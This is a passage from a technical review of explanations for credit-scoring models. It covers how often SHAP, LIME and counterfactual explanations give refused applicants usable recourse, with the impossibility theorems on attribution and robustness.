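Cheon and colleagues tested the usual lists on three public datasets. HELOC, which the credit-scoring company FICO released, has 5,842 applications for home equity loans (loans against the value of a house) after cleaning. Give Me Some Credit has records of 120,268 borrowers, and German Credit is much smaller. They trained three models on each dataset: a logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost, a widely used kind of gradient-boosted trees. They converted most features into yes-or-no questions, such as whether monthly income is at least 5,000, so they could check every possible change. They then built lists of up to four features for everyone the model refused.

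On the HELOC data, a logistic regression model refused 56.1% of applicants. Of these, 41.0% could have won approval by changing one feature, and 36.8% needed to change two or more together. The remaining 22.2% had fixed predictions, meaning no change open to them would have reversed the refusal. The SHAP list contained no responsive feature for 77.3% of refused applicants, and the LIME list contained none for 92.7%.

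These failure rates include the 59.0% of refused applicants (36.8% plus 22.2%) whom no single change could have helped, and that is the lowest failure rate any list of single changes could have. The other 41.0% had at least one responsive feature. SHAP found one for a little more than half of them (22.7% of all refused applicants), and LIME for fewer than one in five (7.3%).

The table gives the results for all nine models as percentages of refused applicants. "Filtered" is a version of SHAP that drops unchangeable features before choosing the top four.

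| Data | Model | One change enough | SHAP names such a feature | Filtered SHAP names one | Two or more changes needed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | logistic regression | 41.0 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 36.8 | 22.2 |
| HELOC | random forest | 31.7 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 37.0 | 31.3 |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 25.3 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 21.6 | 53.1 |
| German Credit | logistic regression | 74.2 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 18.3 | 7.4 |
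| German Credit | random forest | 48.0 | 10.9 | 35.4 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 68.2 | 0.9 | 32.7 | 20.0 | 11.8 |
| Give Me Some Credit | logistic regression | 72.4 | 53.2 | 66.9 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| Give Me Some Credit | random forest | 93.2 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0 | 56.7 | 69.4 | 12.5 | 11.5 |

The choice of model affects how many refused applicants receive fixed predictions. On the HELOC data, the share was 53.1% for XGBoost, more than twice that for logistic regression, although the two models separated good from bad risks almost equally well on new data. A lender comparing only their accuracy would have no reason to notice the difference.

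Filtering out features the applicant can't change helps most when there are many of them. Only 9 of the 36 German Credit features are changeable, so unfiltered lists mostly named things like the applicant's age or past delinquencies. For HELOC, where 31 of 43 features are changeable, filtering logistic regression's SHAP lists added only 7 points. Filtered LIME did somewhat worse than filtered SHAP in most cases. Even with filtering, an applicant who changes a listed feature may still be above the cutoff. Under logistic regression, filtered SHAP missed more than half of the German Credit applicants whom one change would have helped.

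A list with only one responsive feature among four is also of little help, because the applicant doesn't know which of the four it is. Under logistic regression, filtered SHAP produced a list of only responsive features for 0.2% of refused HELOC applicants. Cheon and colleagues built their lists based on responsiveness scores to include only responsive features. Those lists had 2.3 features on average, and 59.0% of refused applicants received no list.

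In another respect, the test is too strict with SHAP. It checks each listed feature separately, so a list fails even if it names exactly the two features that an applicant must change together. At the 25% cutoff, a letter to our applicant that named the ratio and the capital would fail, although those are the right two things to work on. Some of the 36.8% may have received such lists, but the published figures don't show how many.

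The shares also depend on which features the researchers treated as changeable. In the HELOC data, a past delinquency can't be undone, but the time since the last one can grow, so changing a "responsive" feature may take several years. In the German data, the size and length of the loan count as unchangeable. That seems too strict if the lender would consider a smaller request, and in the Lending Club files that Fernández-Loría and colleagues examined, asking for less money was often the simplest way to reverse a refusal. Under the constraints listed for the yes-or-no version of Give Me Some Credit, the debt ratio can only rise. If the experiments used that rule as printed, they left out everyone who could have won approval by paying down debt.

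The results cover only one refusal rate per model, so they don't show how the three groups would change with the cutoff. The refusal rate probably affects the fixed share, which is high for HELOC, where the models refused more than half of all applicants, and mostly lower for the other two datasets, where they refused a quarter or fewer.

### The direction and size of the change

Someone who knows that a feature is responsive may still change it by the wrong amount. To examine this, Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost on a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset that kept the original numbers. For each of the 23,459 people the model rejected, they sampled 500 possible values of every changeable feature.

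One refused applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would approve this person at any level below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not between 50.4% and 65.1%. Cutting credit use to 66% would therefore lead to approval, but cutting it to 55% would not. Credit use appeared in the SHAP lists of 32.3% of refused applicants, and 9% of applicants could get approved only by changing it by particular amounts.

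Some applicants would also have to change a feature in an unexpected direction to be approved. SHAP lists included monthly income in 48.1% of cases, and it was responsive in 20.6% of those. But in 10.7% of cases the model would approve the applicant only if their income fell. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 needed to earn at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of the lists contained a feature that was responsive, kept working beyond some threshold and had to move in the direction most people would expect, and no list consisted entirely of such features.

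A lender can prevent both the gap in credit use and the reward for earning less by requiring the model to be monotone. But a monotone model still has a threshold, so an applicant who learns only that the debt-to-income ratio is responsive may lower it from 50% to 45% when the lender would approve at 40%.

### When every score is zero

Our applicant's responsiveness scores are all zero at the 25% cutoff, where no single change is enough, and also at the 15% cutoff, where no combination of changes is enough. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that if every feature scores zero, either the prediction is fixed or the applicant must change several features together. They propose that for a fixed prediction, the lender would withhold the explanation and alert the model's developers or a regulator. If a joint change is needed, the lender would add a warning that changing the features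 separately won't work. However, the scores don't show which case applies.

Withholding the explanation would also deny the applicant the chance to spot a mistake in the file. That chance matters more the harder the refusal seems to reverse.

The two cases do differ in the combinations of facts that are sufficient for refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) applies a known result from logic, that a set of features can reverse a refusal only if it includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason. At 25%, every pair of problems is a sufficient reason. The applicant can't change the default, so they have to improve the ratio to address the pair of default and ratio, and build up capital to address the pair of default and capital. At 15%, the default is a sufficient reason by itself, so the applicant can't reverse the refusal. The same is true whenever at least one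 sufficient reason consists entirely of things the applicant can't change.

Arunkumar V studied rules for access to computer systems and US public benefits, not credit models, but the situation resembles the 15% cutoff. A family applying for public housing may have assets over the limit and also own a suitable home, either of which bars admission. A language model that explained such a refusal mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but a family that got its assets under the limit would be refused again because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems, when a refusal had several reasons, dealing with any one of them was not enough in at least 95% of cases. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of these refusals were fixed. These percentages give every possible combination of facts equal weight, so they don't measure how often real applicants meet the problem.

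Separating the two cases for a credit model requires changing several features at once. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced reachable sets that cover all features jointly. Its procedure runs the model on the records a person could reach. It returns yes if it finds one that the lender would approve, no if it has checked them all and found none, and no verdict if it has checked only some and found none. Our applicant can reach four records, including the current one, with estimated risks of 40%, 30%, 30% and 20%.

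| Cutoff | Scores for default, ratio, capital | Reachable records approved | What is open to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0, 1, 1 | 3 of 4 | improve the ratio or the capital |
| 25% | 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 4 | improve both |
| 15% | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 4 | nothing while the default is on file |

Kothari and colleagues also show that fixed predictions can arise without any modelling mistake. In their example, a lender uses only whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Neither can change from yes to no. Of 42 people for whom both are true, 27 defaulted and 15 repaid, so the most accurate model rejects all 42, including the 15 who would have repaid, and none of them can change that result.

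Listing every reachable record becomes impractical when features are numerous or continuous. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, therefore draw a random sample of joint changes and estimate the share that would bring approval. If none of the sampled changes works, a statistical test can conclude that the share is below some threshold $\tau$. With a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, this takes more than

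$$\frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-\tau)}$$

samples. At an error rate of 5%, 29 samples are enough for a threshold of 10%, and 299 for a threshold of 1%. On German Credit, where the researchers could compare the estimates with exact values, a sample of 30 detected 88.0% of the unresponsive predictions and raised false alarms in 0.1% of cases.

But an applicant whose prediction is classed as unresponsive may still be able to get approved. Suppose an applicant has seven yes-or-no problems, all changeable, and the lender would approve only if all seven were gone. Only one of the 128 reachable records leads to approval, which is less than 1%, so the test would class the prediction as unresponsive. This hardly matters to a developer looking for faulty models, because few people could make seven changes at once, but it matters more to an applicant who could. A list of all reachable records would show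 that applicant which changes lead to approval.

The same paper describes a way to find out what prevents a person's approval, which is to lift one constraint at a time and measure how much the share of successful changes rises. In a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, 17.3% of those with an unfavourable prediction could not change it, even by clearing their criminal history within the model. Lifting the constraints on age at release and on drug abuse made the largest difference, so these features were mainly responsible. For our applicant at the 15% cutoff, allowing the default to be removed raises the number of reachable records to eight, and the lender would approve only the one with no problems left. The default is therefore the obstacle, and the applicant will have to wait as well as make both improvements.

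All of these checks examine one record at a time, usually from data the lender already has, so they can miss future applicants. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) checks whole groups instead. A group contains everyone, real or possible, with the same unchangeable characteristics, such as age and number of dependants. For linear models, the method can prove that everyone in a group has a route to approval, or that nobody does. On Give Me Some Credit, nobody had a route in 18.3% of 715 groups. On HELOC, everyone in the training data had a route in 91.6% of 155 groups, but every possible member had one in only 54.2%. In more than a third of the HELOC groups, a lender checking only its own records would therefore have missed possible applicants with no route to approval. The method doesn't yet extend to the large tree models that many lenders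 prefer.

### What a particular applicant can change

Apart from the waiting and loan-size questions above, the lending experiments use only constraints that apply to everyone. Kothari and colleagues point out that if no change allowed by these constraints can reverse a refusal, the real applicant can't reverse it either, because they face the same limits and more. But when the procedure does find changes that would reverse a refusal, the applicant may still be unable to make them. Audits of this kind can therefore show that a model leaves some people with no way to get approved, but they can't certify that everyone has one.

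Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, measured how much limits on what each applicant can change might matter. They used artificial loan records modelled on German Credit, with four features that people can change in principle: income, savings, loan length and loan size. They made some of these unavailable to each applicant at random, then searched for changes that would bring approval and leave the applicant with a realistic profile. The search succeeded for 95.9% of applicants when all four features were available, 79.6% with three, 53.9% with two and 22.0% with one.

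Requiring a realistic profile accounts for part of this fall. Without that requirement, success rates were higher but followed a similar trend. A faster method that treated realism as a preference found a route for 83.6% of applicants with one changeable feature, but only about a quarter of all its recommendations in that setting led to a profile at least as likely as the original. The researchers had no data on what real borrowers can change, so the figures show how sensitive recourse is to personal limits, not how common those limits are. They suggest asking applicants which features they can change, and how hard each change would be, before recommending anything.

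For our applicant, the answers could matter as much as the cutoff. If rent and loan payments take up the whole income, household capital may be changeable in principle but not for this person. At the 35% cutoff, improving the ratio would still be enough. At 25%, the only plan required improving both the ratio and household capital, so the applicant would be refused until the default leaves the record. The model, the cutoff, the three equal weights and the letter are all the same as when the applicant could change household capital.

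## What has been proved about attributions and recourse

So far, the weights have not helped our applicant because they leave out the cutoff and what the applicant can change. Two groups have proved limits on how far a better attribution method, or a better way of reading the weights, could solve this problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that SHAP and similar methods are not a reliable guide even to whether raising a feature would raise or lower the estimated risk. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that for some models, no attribution method can both point every applicant towards approval and give similar applicants similar advice.

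### Completeness and linearity

The result from Bilodeau and colleagues applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, the property that the weights add up to the gap between the applicant's estimate and the baseline. In symbols,

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

where $f$ is the model's estimate, $x$ is the applicant's record and the last term is the average estimate over the baseline $\mu$, which can be one reference record or many.

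Linearity concerns models without interactions, in which the estimate is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. A method is linear if it gives each feature in such a model the weight that feature would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, the two properties require each feature's weight in these models to equal the value of its function for the applicant minus that function's average over the baseline.

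SHAP has both properties. When the features are switched one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's, the changes in the estimate add up to the difference between the two estimates. This is true for every order, so the features' average changes over all orders add up to the same difference. In a model without interactions, switching a feature changes the estimate by the same amount at any point in the order, so the other features don't affect its weight.

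Integrated Gradients, a method developed for neural networks, moves in a straight line from the baseline record to the applicant's in tiny steps. At each step, it multiplies the slope of the estimate along each feature by the distance moved in that feature, and adds the result to the feature's weight. The amounts added at each step sum to the change in the estimate over that step, so the final weights sum to the total change, provided the model is smooth enough. Without interactions, the slope along a feature depends only on that feature, so the method is also linear. LIME's weights need not sum to the total change, so the theorem doesn't cover LIME.

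### One weight, three slopes

Suppose an applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 45% and the reference applicant has a ratio of 20%. The table shows three models without interactions. In each, the estimated risk changes linearly between the values shown, with the other features fixed at the applicant's values.

| Model | Risk at a ratio of 20% | Risk at 40% | Risk at 45% | Weight of the ratio | Effect of cutting the ratio from 45% to 40% |
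|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 38% | 40% | 10 points | 2 points lower |
| B | 30% | 40% | 40% | 10 points | none |
| C | 30% | 42% | 40% | 10 points | 2 points higher |

Any complete and linear method gives the ratio a weight of 10 points in all three models, because the weight depends only on the risks at 20% and 45%. A weight of zero can also mislead. If we change model A only at low ratios, so that the risk at a ratio of 20% is 40%, the same as at 45%, the weight drops to zero, but cutting the ratio from 45% to 40% helps as much as before.

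Using many reference records instead of one doesn't prevent this. The weight then depends on the curve's average over those records, and changing the curve far from the applicant can give that average any value. This is the main idea of the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, who construct a model with any given weight and any given behaviour near the applicant. They do this for several features at once, so three equal weights are compatible with any combination of slopes near the applicant.

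To state the result exactly, they treat reading the weights as a test. A user has to decide whether the model's output rises or falls with a feature, and may use any rule, even a partly random one, that takes the weights as its input. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the rising model on which the rule does worst, and sensitivity is the same for falling models. The theorem is

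$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin scores 1/2 on each, and always answering "rising" scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so guessing already reaches the limit. A rule may still do well on many models. But the user can't tell from the weights whether their model is one of them, and without knowing more about it, they can't claim to do better than guessing.

The same bound holds for any other two behaviours near the applicant, such as one where a given cut in the ratio brings the risk below the cutoff and one where it doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues deliberately chose an easy version of the recourse task, in which the user only has to say whether raising or lowering the feature gives the higher output on average. Our applicant also needs to know whether a cut is large enough to bring the risk below the cutoff.

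The theorem has three main conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, although the authors expect the same argument to work for features with more than a few separate values. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes being considered. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the bent curves, and neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

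Our three-feature example doesn't meet these conditions, because each feature has only two values, with none in between where the curve could bend. Its weights correctly give the effect of bringing each feature to its baseline value. The theorem also doesn't cover a lender that requires its model to be monotone, because that requirement rules out model C. But models A and B are both monotone and give the ratio the same weight, so the applicant still can't tell whether cutting the ratio by 5 percentage points would help.

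### Simple models, trained networks and a remedy

Very simple models can also produce misleading weights. For the model $ax^2-x$ and an applicant at $x=1$, the weight is $0.4a-1$ if the baseline records average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The slope at $x=1$ is $2a-1$. If $a=1$, the weight is −0.6 but the slope is +1, so raising the feature raises the output despite the negative weight. Bilodeau and colleagues draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution and calculate that the weight and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. This holds with any power of $x$ from 2 upwards in place of $x^2$, if that power averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline records and, as the proof assumes, the records themselves average 0.

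Experiments also tested attributions on small neural networks, ten for each of eight public datasets, one of them about credit approval. For 20 records, each numerical feature was moved up and down by as much as a tenth of its range to check whether the feature's weight had predicted the better direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the applicant's own position sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

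A sensible user could get more from SHAP than this experiment suggests. An applicant with a below-average income usually gets a positive weight for income, because it adds to the estimated risk. The experiment treats a positive weight as a prediction that raising income would raise the risk. In a linear model that prediction is wrong for every below-average value, but a user who knows the value is below average can work out the right direction. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's lowest value as the baseline than with its average, which fits this explanation, because no applicant is below the lowest value. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because the user's rule can use the applicant's record and the baseline.

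As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on altered records and checking how the output changes. They prove that this can show whether the output responds to a feature at all, as long as there is a known limit on how steep the model can be. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with a probability above 90% and no false alarms, that a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. A limit on steepness doesn't fix SHAP, because the theorem holds for such models too.

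The responsiveness scores and reachable sets in the previous section are searches of this kind. Lenders can run them, but applicants usually can't because they have no access to the model.

### Other tests of what weights reveal

Another response is to give up one of the two properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. It builds its weights from simple models that output 1 inside some region and 0 outside. The theorem no longer applies to these weights, but they may still not show how the model responds to a change.

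Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation gives any information about the model beyond the prediction. They start with all the models that would give this applicant this estimate, then keep only those that would also give this explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set of models is less able to fit random data than the original set. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can fit any sample of other applicants and still produce the required weights. SHAP passes if the depth is limited and the sample is large enough.

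Weights can pass the test without being useful to an applicant. The proof for trees of limited depth relies on the average prediction, which anyone can calculate by subtracting the sum of the weights from the applicant's estimate, but knowing the average doesn't help the applicant decide what to change. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient.

They also consider the objection that an explanation of one decision only has to concern that decision. They answer that the methods calculate explanations from the model's behaviour on other inputs, so explanations should give some information about that behaviour. For recourse, a simpler answer is that the applicant wants to know how the lender would treat a different record, the one they will have after making changes.

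### An explanation as a direction

The theorem of Fokkema and colleagues covers any method that gives each feature a number, whether or not the method satisfies completeness or linearity. They read the numbers as a direction. A positive number means raising the feature, a negative one means lowering it, and their relative sizes give the proportions in which to change the features. *Mathematical foundations of explainable AI and advances in bandit optimisation* (2026), a dissertation from the University of Amsterdam, proposes the same reading because it is often unclear what "importance" means in these methods. Applicants who treat a list of reasons as advice read it in a similar way, although SHAP's designers didn't define its weights as directions.

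Suppose applicants can change their records by at most some distance $\delta$. A method is recourse sensitive if, for everyone who can reach approval, its weights point towards an approved record within that distance. If there are several such records, the weights may point to any of them, and if there are none, they may point anywhere. The length of the weight vector doesn't matter. A method is robust if its weights are a continuous function of the record, so that they never jump when the record changes slightly. The usual argument for robustness is that similar applicants should get similar advice.

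The theorem is that for some continuous models, no method is both recourse sensitive and robust. To see why, suppose that a lender uses a single feature $x$ and approves applicants when $x^2\ge 1$, so it refuses everyone between −1 and 1, and that an applicant can change $x$ by at most 1.2.

| Refused applicant's position | Approved values within reach | The weight must be |
|---|---|---|
| between −1 and −0.2 | −1 and below | negative |
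| from −0.2 to 0.2 | on both sides | positive or negative, but not zero |
| between 0.2 and 1 | 1 and above | positive |

A continuous weight that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 must be zero somewhere in between. The zero can only occur in the middle zone, where every applicant can reach approval, but a weight of zero gives no direction in which to move. A recourse-sensitive method therefore has to jump from negative to positive.

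Rules like this can occur in lending models. The XGBoost model in the previous section would refuse one applicant at middling levels of credit use but approve the same applicant at lower and higher levels. At about 58% credit use, the nearest approved levels would be roughly 7 percentage points away in either direction.

The general theorem requires only that what applicants gain depends solely on the model's output before and after the change, that some improvement is possible in principle, and that applicants are free to move along a continuous stretch of records longer than the distance $\delta$. It still holds if applicants can change only a few features or move only in certain directions. No method can both offer recourse and be continuous for every model, although a method can do both for some models. *Interview met Van Erven* (Starreveld, 2025) states the result without this qualification.

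### What goes wrong in practice

Methods differ in which property they lack. In the example from Fokkema and colleagues with the score $x^2$, SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over nearby points, gives a weight of $2x$. This weight is continuous and has the right sign everywhere except at 0, where it is zero. They found the same problem with an automated check that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When the two were equally bright, the slope-based methods gave every pixel a weight of zero, although darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable.

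Integrated Gradients can fail over a whole range of inputs, which may matter more than failure at a single point. In another of their examples, the user wants to lower a score that peaks at 0 and falls on both sides. With 0 as the baseline, the weight is negative on both sides of the peak, so it always points left. Users far enough to the right should move further right, but the weight points them back towards the peak.

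Counterfactual explanations can provide recourse, but then they are not robust. The theorem applies to them too, because the difference between the suggested record and the applicant's own is a direction. An explanation that gives the nearest approved record within reach always provides recourse, but in our example it recommends 1 to an applicant at 0.01 and −1 to an applicant at −0.01. The same problem arises with two features if the lender refuses everyone inside a circle. An applicant at the centre is equally far from every point on the edge, and a tiny step in any direction makes the point in that direction the nearest.

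Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before robustness if they had to choose. This seems right for lending, because the jump in our example does little harm to either applicant. Both pieces of advice work, and would still work if the record changed slightly before the applicant acted. An applicant at 0.01 who aims for 1 and slips to −0.01 is then 1.01 away, which is still within reach. The jump matters more to a lender that has to explain why two almost identical customers received opposite advice.

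### Equal weights and equally near ways out

In the one-feature example, the tie at 0 is between two equally near ways to get approved. It can't be between contributions, because there is only one feature. Conversely, our applicant has three equal weights at the 25% cutoff but, while the default is on file, can get approved only by improving both the ratio and the capital.

At the 35% cutoff, the two features have equal weights, and improving either the ratio or the capital is enough for approval. Suppose that both features vary continuously, that the model counts each as a problem beyond some threshold, and that applicants have time to improve only one. Some can fix only their ratio, some only their capital, and some either. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for changes to a single feature, a robust method can provide recourse if and only if every refused applicant who has recourse can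 be assigned to one feature and one direction so that the resulting groups don't touch. Here the groups do touch, because a continuous range of applicants connects those who can fix only the ratio to those who can fix only the capital. Somewhere along that range, the advice has to switch abruptly from one feature to the other.

Advice can also switch because the lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies features that carry much of the same information, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. If a lender retrains its model on the same data with a different random seed, either feature can come out as more important. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. It calls the last property completeness, but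 this is unrelated to weights adding up. The paper also wrongly describes the theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness, in the sense of weights adding up, cannot coexist with linearity, though SHAP has both.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the weights over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. Their theorem concerns the importance of features to a whole model, so it doesn't show how often an individual applicant's reasons would change. But it suggests that equal weights are sometimes the most accurate result. If so, calculating the weights more carefully won't always break the tie, and the applicant will need some other way to choose which feature to change.

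### Models that escape

Recourse and robustness are compatible if the approved records form a convex set, which means that every record on the straight line between two approved records is also approved. Fokkema and colleagues prove that each refused applicant then has a single nearest approved record, which shifts smoothly as the applicant's own record changes. This holds for logistic regression if the model uses the features without transforming them and applicants can change their features freely. It can fail if the model also includes the square of a feature.

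The absence of interactions isn't enough either. In our model at the 35% cutoff, the lender approves someone with a moderate ratio and little capital, and someone with a high ratio and plenty of capital. But it refuses a person halfway between them if that person has a high ratio and too little capital.

The theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues also doesn't apply to linear models, because each feature's slope is the same everywhere. Dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives that slope. But as in the Lending Club example, the applicant can't work out how much change would be enough for approval without the score and the cutoff.

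Neither theorem establishes how often applicants get bad advice. One shows only that a rich class of models contains a misleading one, and the other that there is some model on which every method fails. A lender's model might cause few problems or many, so failure rates have to come from tests on loan data, such as the tests in the previous section.

### Giving more than one direction

Fokkema and colleagues suggest that an explanation could be a set of directions instead of a single one. In the one-feature example, everyone between −0.2 and 0.2 would receive both directions. Someone who moves from 0.1 to 0.3 would lose one direction but keep the other, so the advice would never reverse.

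Leofante and Potyka (2023) turn this idea into a guarantee in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*. Their method lists the approved record nearest to the applicant and every other approved record that is further away by no more than a chosen margin. If two refused applicants are less than half that margin apart, the nearest approved record for each is always on the other's list. With a margin of 0.4, for example, applicants at 0.1 and −0.05 both have 1 and −1 on their lists. The guarantee doesn't cover records near the edge of the margin, which can drop off the list after a small change. The list can also be infinitely long, because it includes records just beyond 1 and −1, so the lender has to select a few to show the applicant.

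## Counterfactual explanations and the choice among many

A lender can explain its decision by showing applicants a few records it would have approved, instead of giving weights for the features. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this for automated decisions of all kinds. In their loan example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered a loan at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation names some features and gives other values for them at which the model would have returned a different result, with everything else unchanged. Ideally, it describes the smallest such change.

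This counterfactual tells the applicant much more than a weight of 10 points for income would. The applicant learns that income has to rise, that £15,000 is enough, and that nothing else has to change. The lender can also check the statement by running the model on the altered record. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that counterfactuals are therefore always true of the model, whereas an approximation such as LIME's may not be. The lender can also give a counterfactual without disclosing how the model works, which was a large part of the proposal's appeal.

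### Finding the nearest approved record

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the model fixed and search for a new record:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ is the altered record, $f(x')$ is the model's estimate for the altered record, and $y'$ is the target estimate, which for a lender would be the cutoff. The distance $d(x,x')$ measures how much the record has changed, and $\lambda$ sets how much hitting the target matters. If $\lambda$ is small, the search stays close to the applicant's record and may stop short of approval. The procedure therefore raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the estimate is close enough to $y'$.

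The distance has to combine pounds, percentages and years. The formula they suggest is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much people in the data typically differ on it. To calculate it, one takes the feature's median, works out how far each person is from that median, and takes the median of those distances.

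Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a refused applicant with an income of $30,000 and a balance of $200. The lender would have approved an income of $35,000 with a balance of $400. If the median absolute deviations were $10,000 for income and $400 for the balance (made-up figures), each change would add 0.5 to the distance, for a total of 1. Suppose the lender would also have approved an income of $45,000 with the balance unchanged. That record is 1.5 away, so the search prefers the two smaller changes. The applicant has to make both, because the explanation gives no assurance that either alone would be enough.

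The choice of distance can change the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a college grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. When the distance was the sum of the squared differences, the recommended exam score was 20.6 and the grade average was 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Dividing each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With the formula above, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and only the exam score changed, to 34.9. That formula uses absolute differences, which tend to leave most features unchanged, while squared differences favour many small changes over one large one.

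The number of features an applicant must change also depends on the model. Mc Grath and colleagues generated counterfactuals for 5,000 home equity applications with 22 features each. The average explanation changed 1.5 features for gradient-boosted trees and 8.9 for a neural network, although the two models had similar accuracy (74% and 71%). Giving the most predictive features priority in the distance measure shortened the explanations for logistic regression from 4.9 features to 4.0, but hardly helped with the neural network. An applicant who has to change nine features at once may not find the explanation much more useful than a list of weights.

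### Equally near records

Counterfactuals do distinguish the three lenders from the earlier example, because they depend on the cutoff. But at 35%, with the default still on file, there are two equally near counterfactuals, one with a better debt-to-income ratio and one with more household capital. For yes-or-no features, the usual distance counts how many have changed, and each of these counterfactuals changes one. The two features had equal weights, and now they tie on distance too. A search that returns a single answer will pick one of the two for some irrelevant reason, such as its random starting point. If it picks capital, an applicant who can't save but could easily have paid down debt won't be told that paying down debt would have been enough.

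With more features, the number of ties grows quickly. Suppose that ten problems each add 3 points to the baseline risk of 10%, so the estimate is again 40%, and that the cutoff is 25%. The applicant has to remove five of the problems, and any five will do. The number of minimal sets is

$$\binom{10}{5}=\frac{10!}{5!\,5!}=252$$

and all of them are five changes away. Now suppose that this applicant can change only six of the ten features. Only six of the 252 sets consist entirely of those features. If the lender picks a set without knowing what the applicant can change, the chance that the applicant can carry it out is 1 in 42. The other 41 times, the explanation is true but useless, and the applicant may wrongly conclude that there is no way to get the loan.

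Exact ties are less common when features vary continuously, because one record is usually slightly nearer than the rest. The choice is still just as arbitrary to the applicant. If savings vary widely among past borrowers and debt ratios don't, a large change in savings counts as a small distance, so the advice will tend to be to save more, regardless of how hard that is for the applicant.

### Several explanations at once

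Listing several counterfactuals, as Leofante and Potyka do for the sake of robustness, can also help with ties. Wachter and colleagues already suggested that several different ones might help more than the nearest, and noted that searches from different starting points often end at different records. The method of Mothilal and colleagues, known as DiCE, looks for variety directly. It chooses $k$ altered records $c_1,\dots,c_k$ together, so as to minimise

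$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first term penalises records that the model would not approve. It drops to zero once a record is safely past the cutoff, so improving the record further brings no benefit. The middle term keeps the records close to the applicant's own, and the determinant of $K$ rewards differences among the generated records. The two $\lambda$s balance closeness and variety.

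For two records at a distance $D$ from each other, the determinant is $1-1/(1+D)^2$, which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. In the three-feature example, let the distance be the share of features that differ. The record with a better ratio and the record with more capital differ in two of the three features, so $D$ is 2/3 and the determinant is 0.64. Showing the applicant one of these records twice would give the same average closeness but a determinant of zero. The formula therefore gives a higher score to showing both, and the tie at the 35% cutoff is no longer a problem.

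The problem remains when there are 252 sets. If the applicant's six changeable features could be any six of the ten, showing four different sets raises the chance that at least one is feasible to no more than 4 in 42, or about 10%. Asking the applicant which features can change helps more. DiCE accepts a list of features that may change and limits on their values, such as a maximum income. With the six features entered, every explanation it finds would use only those. The search can still fail because it follows the slope of a complicated function and may get stuck before it reaches an approved record, so a failed search is not evidence that the applicant has no way to get approved.

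### What a true explanation can leave out

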